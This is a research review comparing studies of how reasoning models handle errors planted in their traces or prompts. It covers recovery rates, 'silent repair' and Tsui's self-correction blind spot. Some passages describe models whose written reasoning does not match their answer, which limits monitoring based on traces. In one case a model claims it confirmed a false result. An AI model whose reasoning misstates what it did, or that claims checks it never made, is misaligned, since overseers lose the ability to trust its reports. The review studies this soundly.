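The table compares Yang and colleagues' design with the one that alters a single step. For each difference, the last column shows whether an experiment has varied it alone, or nearly alone.

| Difference | Inserted openings (2025) | One altered step (2026) | Separate test |
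|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the insertion | None | 10–90% of a correct trace | Yes, for off-topic text |
| Author of the trace | Another model or the researchers | The model itself, apart from one step | Yes, with small effects |
| Amount inserted | A tenth of a trace up to a whole one | One step or sentence | Only at the opening |
| Kind of error | Filler, wrong topic, altered question or wrong solution | Wrong step, false fact or wrong topic | Partly |
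| Problems | Includes some the model fails unaided | Every model had solved them | Not for wrong solutions |
| Models | R1-Distill, s1.1, EXAONE Deep | R1-Distill, EXAONE Deep and others | The two sets overlap |

The choice of models can explain little of the difference, because both studies tested R1-Distill and EXAONE Deep models. Who wrote the trace also seems to matter less than von Recum and colleagues suggest when they object to openings the model didn't write. In one of their own experiments, a different model continued the trace after the change at the 30% cut. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued a trace by the 1.5B model and in 99.3% when it continued its own. The 1.5B model recovered in 67.1% of cases with QwQ's traces and in 65.3% with its own. Li and Goyal found a similarly small effect when they took distracting text from other models.

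The text before the insertion matters much more, at least when the insertion is off topic. In Li and Goyal's test, the 32B R1-Distill model's recovery rate more than tripled when one paragraph of its own text came before the distraction. All the models they tested had solved those problems in every attempt, so recovery can fall sharply even on problems that are easy for them.

Even within the 2026 study, recovery depended heavily on the kind of error. At the 10% cut in mathematics, EXAONE Deep 32B answered correctly 99.3% of the time after a wrong step, but only 48.7% of the time after a single sentence that began an unrelated line of thought. In logic, its accuracy after the unrelated sentence was 41.0%. The study inserted these sentences into the model's own traces for problems it had solved, so a high recovery rate from wrong steps does not imply a high recovery rate from a change of topic.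 Other models recovered more often, and the 32B R1-Distill model answered correctly 94.1% of the time after the unrelated sentence in mathematics.

Nobody has made the same comparison for wrong solutions. Yang and colleagues tested these only on questions that the 1.5B R1-Distill model had sometimes got wrong, whereas von Recum and colleagues used only problems that it had solved. The studies also differ in the amount of wrong text. To find out how much each difference contributes, an experiment would need to use one set of problems and lengthen the error from a single step to a whole solution.

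Evidence from another setting suggests that the amount or content of wrong reasoning can matter a great deal. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gave AI agents steps from earlier attempts at scientific tasks. On two of the tasks, working out a molecule's structure from spectra and identifying inorganic substances, late steps from a failed attempt cut the success rate to 12% or less. These agents were given most of a failed investigation, and their tasks are harder to redo from the beginning than a competition problem the model can already solve.

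### Larger and newer models

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested a wider range of model sizes, including commercial models. They cut the worked solutions supplied with the GSM8K problems partway through, then made an altered version of each by changing the result of one equation. Thirteen models completed both versions, on 100 problems for each kind of change. They measured robustness by dividing accuracy after the altered version by accuracy after the correct one.

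Accuracy fell most for the small models, from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B, from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B and from 96% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 98% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained one percentage point, which is well within chance for 100 problems.

Aravindan and Kejriwal summarize the trend as a rise in robustness from about 0.42 at the smallest sizes to between 0.80 and 0.90 above 500 billion parameters. The range in their table is wider, from 0.28 for Ministral 3B to between 0.92 and 1.00 for the models they place at 500 billion or more. The 0.42 is probably the value of a fitted line at one billion parameters, which is smaller than any model they tested. They also had to guess the sizes of the closed models. Most of the gain seems to come below 100 billion parameters, since Llama 4 Scout (109 billion) and Qwen3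 (235 billion) did at least as well as DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large, which have nearly 700 billion each.

These results do not cover errors in a model's own reasoning trace. The altered text came from the data set, and the paper does not state whether it was placed in the user's message or the model's turn, though the answers suggest the user's message. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, corrected a false subtraction and added that "the partial solution had a typo", which is how a model would refer to text it had been given. Several of the models, including Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o-mini, are not reasoning models, and the paper does not state whether the others used their reasoning modes.

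Llama 3.1 8B kept 64% of its accuracy after one false result, whereas the 8B R1-Distill model, also built on Llama, answered correctly in at least 92% of cases after a wrong step in harder mathematics. This suggests that training on reasoning traces may matter more than size at this scale, but the comparison cannot establish that because the errors, the problems and probably the conversation turn containing the error all differ.

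No published study up to early October 2026 appears to have repeated the single-step experiment on newer reasoning models. The closest results concern errors still in the trace when reasoning ends. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models on questions that require facts from several texts. A wrong conclusion written into the trace often overrode the evidence when the model gave its answer. For the 4B and 14B Qwen3 models, the last line of the trace alone was almost as useful as the whole trace, with accuracy within two points. A model that is still reasoning can check a wrong step, but it has little chance to do so once the error has become the trace's conclusion.

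## False calculation results: adopted, corrected aloud or corrected silently

In *Process or Result?*, Cui and colleagues (2025) took finished traces of long calculations and changed one or more digits of the final result, leaving the correct working in place. Models that read such a trace often repeated the false result. In March 2026, Phan and colleagues planted a small arithmetic error at the start of a trace. Several of their models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion, ended the trace, and then gave the right answer without mentioning the error.

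### Correct working, false result

One of Cui and colleagues' calculations is 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, which equals 159,973,388,714,262. Changing one digit turns the product into 159,973,389,714,262, which is one million too high.

After reading a trace with this false product, DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication, adding the partial products one by one. Every running total was correct until the last addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082, where the model wrote the false product even though those two numbers add up to the correct product.

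Doubao, a model by the Chinese company ByteDance, did something similar when adding two large numbers. It worked column by column and correctly found a 9 in the hundred-millions column, but wrote the planted digit, 7, there when it combined the columns. Kimi k1.5, by Moonshot AI, had to multiply 6,031,872 by 7. It correctly split the product into 42,000,000 and 223,104, but gave the total as 42,225,104 instead of 42,223,104.

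All three models redid the calculation, got the intermediate results right and still ended with the false number. They could have copied it from the text they had been given, which is probably easier for a language model than a long addition. A written recalculation is therefore weak evidence that the model checked the result. OpenAI's o3-mini repeated a false product and even added that it had used standard multiplication, "confirming that the final answer is correct".

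### The compromising rate

Cui and colleagues measured adoption digit by digit. D_T is the number of digits they changed, and D_CPT is the number of those false digits that reappear in the model's answer. The score is

compromising rate = D_T / (2D_T − D_CPT)

With one changed digit, a model that restores the correct digit scores 1 / (2 − 0) = 0.5, and a model that repeats the false one scores 1 / (2 − 1) = 1, so the scale starts at 0.5. An average of 0.75 over one-digit cases means that the model adopted the false result half the time. The score is harder to interpret when several digits are changed. A model that repeats two of four false digits scores 4 / (8 − 2) = 0.67, which is below the scale's midpoint of 0.75.

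The formula also does not clearly account for wrong answers other than the planted one. Cui and colleagues include two such answers by DeepSeek-R1 among their examples of compromised reasoning. In one example, they had changed four digits of the product, and the model answered 159,973,350,017,180 because it left out the last partial product. This differs from the correct number in seven places, so it cannot be the planted result. In the other, they had changed six digits, and the model reached 160,000,000,000,000 by rounding.

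### Which models resisted

The printed examples include three cases in which two models received the same false number, without any added instruction to check it.

| Calculation | Digits changed | Repeated the false result | Gave the correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of a 15-digit and a 13-digit number | 1 | Doubao | o3-mini |
| Product of an 8-digit and a 7-digit number | 2 | o3-mini | OpenAI's o1 |
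| Word problem about selling eggs | 1 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |

These are single answers, so they don't show how often each model adopts or corrects a false result, and o3-mini did both. Across all the word problems, o3-mini resisted false results much better than DeepSeek-R1. In all its printed answers, o1 corrected the false result. In two of them, it pointed out the error in the earlier working. In a third, it wrote that it was ignoring the previous reasoning and added the numbers again.

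Cui and colleagues link the adoption of false results to too little reasoning. Models given an altered trace often reasoned for less time than they had originally needed to solve the problem, sometimes over 60% less. On the three word problems for which Cui and colleagues compare times, DeepSeek-R1 took less time than before and o3-mini took more. On the other word problems, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes returned no answer. Cui and colleagues argue that a careful model should take longer, because it has to solve the problem, read the earlier reasoning and compare the two. That seems right for long multiplication, where there is no quick way to confirm every digit, but it would not hold for problems whose answers are easy to check.

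The models resisted larger alterations better, as Yee and colleagues had also found. The one-digit change in the product above alters its value by less than one part in a hundred million, so a rough estimate would not expose it. Only an exact calculation would, and language models are not reliable at those. However, the number of changed digits is an imperfect measure of size, because one false digit at the front of a number changes its value more than several at the end.

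Cui and colleagues also wrote three increasingly explicit instructions meant to make the models work more carefully. With the least explicit one, Kimi k1.5 and o3-mini each still repeated a single false digit in a word problem. In an earlier experiment by Yee and colleagues, asking models to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes" raised recovery slightly for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and had no detectable effect on Llama 3. Scrambling ten characters in the text before the error worked better, raising recovery in all three models.

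### What the altered results can show

Cui and colleagues used only six word problems, taken from a set that puts very large numbers into simple school problems. For example, a farmer's ducks lay 8,488,302 eggs a day. The printed arithmetic examples all use the same addition and the same multiplication. With so few questions, a ranking of the five models could easily change with a different selection of problems.

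The placement of the error matters more. The altered trace was in the prompt, below the problem and the words "Below is your previous thought", and the models then started reasoning anew instead of continuing the trace in their own turn. They may have treated it as reliable material from the user.

The altered traces were also complete and confidently worded. The addition trace gives the false total several times and includes a claim that a second method produced the same result. It still contains the correct intermediate figure of 910 million, which contradicts the 710 million in its conclusion. Yee and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 recovered much less often when a wrong result appeared twice.

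This could explain why adoption was so common here, whereas von Recum and colleagues found that most models almost always recovered from a wrong step in their own traces. Those wrong steps came before the model had finished, with no claim that they had been verified. Cui and colleagues' results therefore apply best to the narrower case of a model reading a completed solution with correct working and a slightly false result. In that case, models often adopted the false result despite the correct working. Cui and colleagues also found that changing the end of a trace affected answers more than altering its structure did.

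### A wrong trace with a right answer

Phan and colleagues placed errors inside the trace of the model being tested. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, they had GPT-5 write a short opening that sounded like a reasoning model thinking aloud. GPT-5 had to make an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible calculation, give no hint that anything was wrong, and stop there. They put each opening directly after the marker that starts the trace and let the tested model continue. They call the test sets GSM8K-Error and MATH500-Error.

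In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening contains the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 for the eggs she uses. The 32B R1-Distill model continued with 16 − 6 = 10 eggs and 10 × $2 = $20 a day, then closed the trace. It then wrote a full solution as its answer, with 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and the correct total of 9 × $2 = $18. Neither the trace nor the answer mentions the discrepancy.

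This kind of silent repair was the most common outcome for the 14B and 32B R1-Distill models on GSM8K-Error. Across the three R1-Distill models (8B, 14B and 32B), it occurred in 55–78% of cases on GSM8K-Error and in 41–59% on MATH500-Error. On GSM8K-Error, these models repaired the error within the trace in less than 6% of cases.

Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected the error within the trace in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K-Error and 81.9% on MATH500-Error, and silently corrected it in another 20.1% and 10.8%. In total, it recovered in about 63% of cases on the easy problems and 93% on the harder ones, the reverse of what difficulty alone would suggest. This may be because the model reasons longer about hard problems and has more chances to recheck its first steps.

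Phan and colleagues also count a trace as repaired if it reaches the right conclusion without mentioning the error, so the figures for repair within the trace are upper limits for explicit repair.

The R1-Distill models could find some of the errors in writing, but they did not always check for them. The 32B model's trace for the ducks problem was short and contained no check even when no error was planted. When Phan and colleagues added the word "Wait" once, the models repaired more of the GSM8K errors in the trace, and silent repair by the 14B and 32B models fell from about three-quarters of cases to less than a third. On MATH500-Error, however, adding "Wait" slightly increased silent repair. The prompted check could fail even on easy problems. In the ducks problem, the 32B model wrote that $20 didn't seem right, repeated the steps with the same false 6, and confirmed $20, but still answered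 $18.

### Did the models remember the answers?

GSM8K and MATH-500 are public, so a model that memorized the answer "$18" in training can give it regardless of what its trace concludes. Memorization is a reasonable suspicion because *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* had reported probable cases of it.

Phan and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K test problems with new names, numbers and settings. For example, a problem about Janet's eggs became one about Carlos, who picks 30 oranges, keeps 6, juices 8 and sells the rest for $1 each. The table gives the percentage of silent repairs on these new problems and in the other variants of the experiment.

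| Version of GSM8K-Error | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill 8B | R1-Distill 14B | R1-Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.1 | 55.1 | 77.4 | 74.0 |
| New problems | 48.7 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Question hidden | 12.1 | 41.4 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2 | 31.6 | 55.3 | 62.6 |
| Trace closed right after the error | 80.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| "Wait" added | 3.0 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.3 |

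The new problems are convincing evidence that silent repair on GSM8K did not come from memorized answers. No model could have seen "16" as the answer to the question about Carlos, yet silent repair remained about as common in the two larger models and became more common in the two smaller ones. GPT-5 kept the sequence of steps from the original problems, so the models may have recognized a familiar type of problem, but they would still have had to work out the answer from the new numbers.

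Phan and colleagues did not rewrite the MATH-500 problems, so the models could still have made some of the silent repairs there from memory. They also don't explain why Qwen3-4B's rate more than doubled. They asked GPT-5 for easy reasoning and short answers, which may have made the new problems simpler.

### Did they solve the problem again?

The model may instead have worked out the solution a second time while writing its answer. The ducks example looks like this, since the answer goes through every step from the number of eggs laid to the money earned. In that case, the model would not need to detect the error, because it would add 3 and 4 again and get 7 as usual.

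To test whether the models were merely ignoring their traces, Phan and colleagues hid the question, so that the model had only the faulty trace to work from. Silent repair became less common but did not disappear. They conclude that the models made some use of their traces. That much follows, because a model without the question has to get its information from the trace.

A model that answers correctly with the question hidden may not have noticed the error. The printed trace still states that Janet starts with 16 eggs, eats 3, uses 4 for muffins and charges $2, which are all the numbers in the problem. A model that recalculates from these numbers will get $18 whether or not it has noticed that 6 is wrong. A better test would also remove the numbers from the trace, but then the model could not recover the right answer. For errors in simple sums, hiding the question can show whether a model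 uses the trace, but not whether it detected the error or only recalculated.

The forced opening phrase, "Based on my thinking above", also does not guarantee that the model will use the trace's conclusion. After this phrase, the 32B model again added 3 and 4 to get 7 and answered $18.

The phrase often had a large effect, although Phan and colleagues describe it as slight. The 8B model's rate on GSM8K-Error fell by more than 23 percentage points. On MATH500-Error, it fell from 58.2% to 32.6% for the 14B model and from 53.8% to 32.2% for the 32B model. Many silent repairs therefore seem to have depended on the model being free to start its answer without referring to the trace. That fits better with the model solving the problem afresh than with it having detected the error and retained that information, although the phrase may also have changed the answers in other ways.

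The 14B and 32B models scored nearly the same whether their traces were closed immediately after the planted sum or they were allowed to reason on to a wrong conclusion. On MATH500-Error, the 32B model scored 53.8% both ways. The wrong conclusion thus had little influence on its answers, as expected if it solved the problem again. But a model that detected the error at once and kept track of it could produce the same result, so this comparison does not show which happened.

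It is more informative about Qwen3-4B. A trace that ends at the error leaves no room for repair within it, so every recovery should count as silent. On GSM8K-Error, this model recovered in 80.5% of such cases, compared with about 63% when it could continue its trace. On these easy problems, continuing from the false sum did more harm than good. On MATH500-Error, it recovered in only 8.4% of cases after the early closure, compared with about 93% otherwise. For the harder problems, it evidently relied on its trace. (Phan and colleagues' table of variants gives its ordinary rate of silent repair on MATH500-Error as 5.8%, not the 10.8% in their main results, but this makes little difference to the comparison.)

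A more direct test would prevent the model from working anything out after the trace. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. They took finished traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and added a conclusion in favour of a different option, sometimes with a supporting argument. Six open reasoning models then answered either immediately or in the usual way, with an optional explanation first.

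On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models usually followed the altered conclusion more often when they had to answer immediately. When the conclusion had no supporting argument, the rate of following it rose from 23% to 77% for the 7B R1-Distill model and from 17% to 40% for the 32B one, but fell from 17% to 12% for QwQ-32B. So when models depart from their trace's conclusion, it is often because of the working they do in the answer.

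Xiong and colleagues describe this increase as consistent, but on 88 questions about world facts from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, consistency with the altered conclusion rose in six of twelve comparisons and fell in the other six. This may be because factual questions depend on recall, which gives a model less to work out in its explanation.

The design also differs from Phan and colleagues' in ways that limit the comparison. Most of each trace was intact and could have led the model back to the original option. The score measures whether the model followed the altered conclusion, not whether it answered correctly. Still, given this result, a strong candidate explanation for the Janet's eggs case is that the model solved the problem again in its answer.

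The simplest explanation for most silent repairs on GSM8K-Error is probably that the model solves the problem again, since the sums are easy enough to redo in a few lines. Phan and colleagues instead propose a "hidden critique ability", in which the model detects the error internally without writing about it. The results of their behavioural controls are compatible with such an ability but can also be explained without it. Their stronger evidence comes from the models' internal activations.

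### Reading the trace as a record

Someone who read only the 32B model's trace would wrongly predict an answer of $20 and would miss the calculation that led to $18, which came after the trace. In this example the answer shows the new working, so a person or program that compares it with the trace can see that one uses 6 eggs and the other 7. The problem is more serious for anyone who monitors only the trace or assumes that the answer merely summarizes it.

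A wrong argument can still lead to a right answer, and Cui and colleagues give examples of the opposite, where the written working was right but the result did not follow from it. Doubao's column addition, for instance, contained no mistake until the model assembled the digits.

A trace's conclusion can also fail to match how the trace handled the inserted step. In a separate experiment, Xiong and colleagues inserted a step that misstated the answer options, for instance by moving each option to the next letter. A model should change its choice to match the new letters only if it accepts them. Another language model judged whether each trace had corrected the step or gone along with it. Averaged over the different kinds of step, the conclusion was consistent with that judgment in only 46–58% of cases on GPQA, depending on the model, and in 49–68% on the MMLU questions.

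Those figures probably exaggerate the problem. A trace that silently ignored the inserted step counted as accepting it, so its unchanged conclusion counted as a mismatch. The models did better when they corrected the step explicitly. An explicit correction is therefore a more reliable guide to the conclusion than the absence of one, which can mean that the model accepted the step or ignored it.

Silent repair is also rare when nobody has planted an error, as Phan and colleagues' unaltered runs show. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in a correct answer. The supporting argument failed in only two of them. One question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency in a model of the instrument. The reasoning model argued that the amplitude falls, which was the wrong quantity, but its answer of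 "down" was right because the added mass also lowers the frequency. Checking only the answer would not have revealed the mistake.

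## The same error in the model's turn and in the user's message

Cui and colleagues put their altered traces in the prompt, while Phan and colleagues put their errors in the model's own trace. The studies also used different problems, models and errors, so comparing them can't show how much placement matters. Tsui's Self-Correction Bench keeps the error the same and changes only where it appears. Fourteen models answering without long reasoning did far worse when a wrong answer or solution was in their own turn than when the same text was in the user's message. Most reasoning models showed little or no difference.

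### One wrong answer in two places

In Tsui's simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 is, and the planted answer is 3. In the internal version, the user asks the question and the model's turn already contains "The answer is 3." The model adds nothing and ends its turn. In the external version, the user's message contains the question and the wrong answer. The model replies "I'm afraid that's not correct" and gives the answer as 2.

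Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on internal errors / accuracy on external errors)

Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's final answer is correct despite the planted error. On a set of trivial questions like the one above, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 99.7% in the external version and 42.7% in the internal one. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997 = 57.2%.

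A blind spot of 0% means the placement made no difference, and 100% means the model never recovered from an internal error. The figure is negative if the model did better with the error in its own turn. If a model gets nothing right in the external version, the ratio is undefined and Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

If a model succeeds when the error is in the user's message but fails when the same error is in its own turn, the failure must have a cause other than missing knowledge.

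Tsui published the study in July 2025 and revised it in 2026, adding logic problems and narrowing the central claim. The main figures did not change. In the 2025 abstract, Tsui wrote that models fail to correct errors "in their own outputs". In the revised paper, Tsui limits the claim to the role under which the text appears in the conversation.

### The test sets

| Test set | Problems | Number | Planted error |
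|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") | Trivial questions about small numbers and the alphabet | 286 | An answer that is off by one, or the wrong one of two options |
| GSM8K-SC | Grade-school word problems | 1,313 | A mistake that GPT-4.1 wrote into a worked solution |
| PRM800K-SC | Competition maths problems | 448 | A genuine mistake in a solution by a language model |

For GSM8K-SC, Tsui told GPT-4.1 which step to corrupt and whether to do it by misreading the problem, choosing a faulty plan or carrying out a sound plan incorrectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash then followed the corrupted reasoning to confirm that it led to a wrong answer.

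One PRM800K-SC problem is to count the ways five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a circular table with each party together. The planted solution correctly counts two ways to arrange the three parties, but it uses 5!/2 = 60 instead of 5! = 120 for the number of orders within each five-member party. Its total is therefore 2 × 60 × 60 × 1 = 7,200. The correct total is 2 × 120 × 120 × 1 = 28,800.

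The models could write up to 1,024 tokens and always chose the most probable next token. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged their answers and agreed with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 95% of a sample of 238. The results barely changed when Tsui made the models' output more random, with average accuracy on internal SCLI5 errors going from 50% to 51%.

### Results without long reasoning

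The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 14 models. In the last three rows, Tsui added a single word to the end of the wrong text in the model's turn.

| Version | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| External error | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Internal error | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Internal error, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Internal error, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
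| Internal error, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Applying the formula to the averages in the table gives about 45% for SCLI5, 79% for GSM8K-SC and 68% for PRM800K-SC.

Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model families and sizes. That fits the results on the two sets of worked solutions, where no model recovered from more than 58% of internal errors. It doesn't fit the results on SCLI5, where five models corrected more than 80% of the trivial errors in their own turn and five corrected fewer than 14%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6%, so its blind spot there can't have been above about 2%. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with their reasoning mode switched off, each corrected about one of the 286 errors. Llama 4 Scout's success on the trivial questions didn't carry over to GSM8K-SC, where it recovered from only 24% of the errors.

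Anthropic's models were among the few closed models that allowed prefilling, so Tsui could test two of them. The blind spot averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Haiku's rose with difficulty, from 16% on SCLI5 to 63% on GSM8K-SC and 79% on PRM800K-SC, while Sonnet 4's was largest on the trivial SCLI5 questions, at 57%, and about 33% and 34% on the other two sets. Both models have since been superseded.

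The logic problems come from BIG-Bench Mistake. In one task, the model has to follow objects through a series of swaps, and in the other, it has to find an order that fits a list of clues. Four models without long reasoning had an average blind spot of 62.8%, close to the figure for mathematics. Qwen3-14B had the largest blind spot, on the swaps task, where it was right 99.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 9.6% of the time when it was in its own turn.

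The blind spot is a ratio, so it is a poor guide to how many answers a model loses. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.1% in the external version to 2.0% in the internal one, a blind spot of 89%. Qwen3-14B fell from 70.5% to 25.4%, a blind spot of 64%. Llama has the larger blind spot, but it lost 16 percentage points while Qwen lost 45.

### What "Wait" adds

Adding "Wait" after the wrong text reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% in relative terms, from 64.5% to about 7%, and raised average accuracy on internal errors from 29% to 75%. "But" and "However" also helped, removing about two-thirds of the blind spot, judging by the averages in the table.

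Tsui concludes that the models' ability to correct errors was present but inactive, and the GSM8K-SC results support this well. The 14 models answered correctly 80% of the time after "Wait", compared with 18% without it. Each correct answer requires working out a particular number, and a single word can't teach a model arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to solve many of the problems they had failed.

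SCLI5 is weaker evidence. In 142 of its 286 questions, the model has to say which of two numbers is larger or smaller. The planted answer is always wrong, so a model that switches to the other number whenever it reads "Wait" gets all of these right. All the test sets contain only wrong text, so the gains don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, which one would also need to know before using it in practice.

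With "Wait" added, a model can also exceed its accuracy in the external version. Llama 3.3 70B answered 35.9% of the PRM800K-SC problems correctly when the error was in the user's message, but 46.0% when the error was in its own turn and followed by "Wait". Some of its failures in the external version therefore had causes other than missing knowledge, such as accepting the user's solution.

### Reasoning models

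Tsui reports that the blind spot of reasoning models is small and sometimes negative. The table shows the accuracy of six models and their reasoning counterparts on internal errors, averaged over the three test sets.

| Without long reasoning | Internal error | Then "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart | Internal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7 | 90.2 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 90.8 |
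| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 11.7 | 86.8 | Reasoning on | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning off | 10.4 | 86.0 | Reasoning on | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 4.5 | 79.3 | Reasoning on | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, reasoning off | 32.8 | 85.6 | Reasoning on | 87.6 |

The Qwen3 rows are the most informative because the same model produced both results. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on. Its weights, and therefore its knowledge of arithmetic, were the same in both modes, so the mode evidently determines whether the model re-examines what is already in its turn. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because the text used to train reasoning models contains many corrections and ordinary training data contains almost none.

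"Wait" brought most of the models close to their reasoning counterparts, and two of them slightly above. Qwen3-32B remained ten points behind.

Some reasoning models do have a substantial blind spot. Tsui gives full figures for two R1-Distill models built on Llama. The last column shows the blind spots of comparable ordinary Llama models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Test set | External error | Internal error | Blind spot | Ordinary Llama |
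|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | SCLI5 | 90.6 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 82.9 |
| R1-Distill 8B | GSM8K-SC | 69.2 | 59.9 | 13.4 | 97.1 |
| R1-Distill 8B | PRM800K-SC | 49.1 | 48.9 | 0.5 | 88.9 |
| R1-Distill 70B | SCLI5 | 95.8 | 85.0 | 11.3 | 45.8 |
| R1-Distill 70B | GSM8K-SC | 88.9 | 91.6 | −3.1 | 68.9 |
| R1-Distill 70B | PRM800K-SC | 62.5 | 65.6 | −5.0 | 31.7 |

The 8B model failed to correct more than half of the trivial errors in its own turn, although it corrected nine in ten when they came from the user. The 70B model had a blind spot of 23% on the logical deduction task, where its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 69.4%. Its blind spot was only 2% on the object swaps.

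### A small blind spot can go with poor repair

On PRM800K-SC, the 8B R1-Distill model had almost no blind spot, yet it gave a wrong answer about half the time whether the error was in its own turn or in the user's message. The near-zero blind spot means only that the error did the same damage, or that the problems were equally hard, in both places. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 34% on the same set but recovered from 57.6% of the errors in its own turn, compared with 48.9% for the 8B model. Accuracy on these errors, rather than the blind spot, measures how often a model repairs errors in its own turn.

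The 8B model's two averages could also be nearly equal even if it solved some problems only in the external version and others only in the internal one. The negative values for the 70B model suggest that this happens, because a model can score higher on internal errors only if it solves some problems in that version that it fails in the external one.

Accuracy also includes every kind of recovery. Tsui had the judging model record whether each continuation went back over the earlier text and admitted a mistake, but the blind spot depends only on the final answer. In the external version, a model can score well by ignoring the user's attempt and solving the problem from scratch, although good performance there is often interpreted as skill at criticizing other people's work.

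On the logical deduction task from BIG-Bench Mistake, the 70B R1-Distill model scored only 25% at finding the first wrong step in written solutions. Tsui found that on problems from the same task, this model reached the right answer 90.5% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 69.4% when it was in the model's own turn. The two tests used different prompts and may have used different selections of problems, but the gap is so large that the model must often have reached the right answer without being able to identify the wrong step.

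### Was the error inside the reasoning trace?

Tsui does not state whether the planted error was inside or outside the thinking markers. If it was inside, the near-zero blind spots show that reasoning models can recover from errors in their traces about as well as from errors in a user's message. If it was outside, the results show recovery from errors in text that looks like an answer, and the model might have opened a new trace after the error and solved the problem there.

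The printed example for PRM800K-SC is an ordinary assistant message with no thinking markers, which supports the second reading, but it may be a general template that Tsui adapted to each model. The models' first words after the error are also inconclusive. QwQ-32B most often began with "Wait", which is typical of a trace. Qwen3-235B, with reasoning on, most often began its responses to the trivial questions with "Step-by-step" in bold, which looks like a heading in a final answer.

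Tsui's list of reasoning models also includes two of Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't write a separate trace. For these reasons, the benchmark is better evidence of how reasoning models handle errors in their own turn than of how they handle errors in their traces. The experiments by Phan and colleagues and by von Recum and colleagues test traces more directly, but have no matching version with the error in the user's message.

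### Other differences between the two versions

Moving the text between the user's message and the model's turn changes what the model has to do next, although Tsui describes the role label as the only cue that differs between the two versions. In the external version, the model starts a new turn and has to write something. In the internal version, its turn may already contain a complete answer, and the most natural continuation is to stop, as the model did in the 1 + 1 example.

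This could account for much of the blind spot even if models treat their own errors and other people's the same way. It would also explain the effect of "Wait", which turns a finished answer into an unfinished one. It fits Yang and colleagues' results too, in which adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after passages that ended with an answer. Sonnet 4's difficulty with the trivial questions may have the same cause, because a one-sentence answer leaves nothing more to write.

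Stopping early is probably not the whole explanation. Phan and colleagues' models had plenty left to write after the false sum and still often carried the error through to the end of the trace. Adding a neutral word such as "So" instead of "Wait" could help measure how much of the blind spot comes from stopping, because the model would have to continue without a hint that something was wrong.

The limit of 1,024 tokens might also have distorted the comparison, because a model that runs out of space can't give its answer. Tsui therefore repeated the PRM800K-SC test with 4,096 tokens for the 14 models without long reasoning. Most results hardly changed, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 93.8% on external errors and only from 47.5% to 50.9% on internal ones, so its blind spot grew from 39% to 46%. The shorter limit did not cause the blind spot in these models, and it made DeepSeek-V3's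 blind spot look smaller.

That is a reason to be cautious about the reasoning models' results, for which Tsui reports no such check. These models write much more before answering, and they may start a full trace from the beginning when the error is in the user's message. If the limit cut off more answers in that version, it would have lowered accuracy there and made the blind spot look smaller than it is. The 8B R1-Distill model's 69.2% accuracy on grade-school problems with the error in the user's message seems low for a reasoning model, which would fit this explanation. A test with a much higher limit would show whether the near-zero and negative values persist.

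### Role or authorship?

These results don't establish that models overlook their own errors and catch other people's, because none of the models wrote the planted text in either version, and the label on the turn is only one possible sign of who did. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from that of the text's position in the conversation, and limits the claims to "conversational role rather than authorship". In two of the models, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that differs between the two roles and influences whether the model corrects the error.

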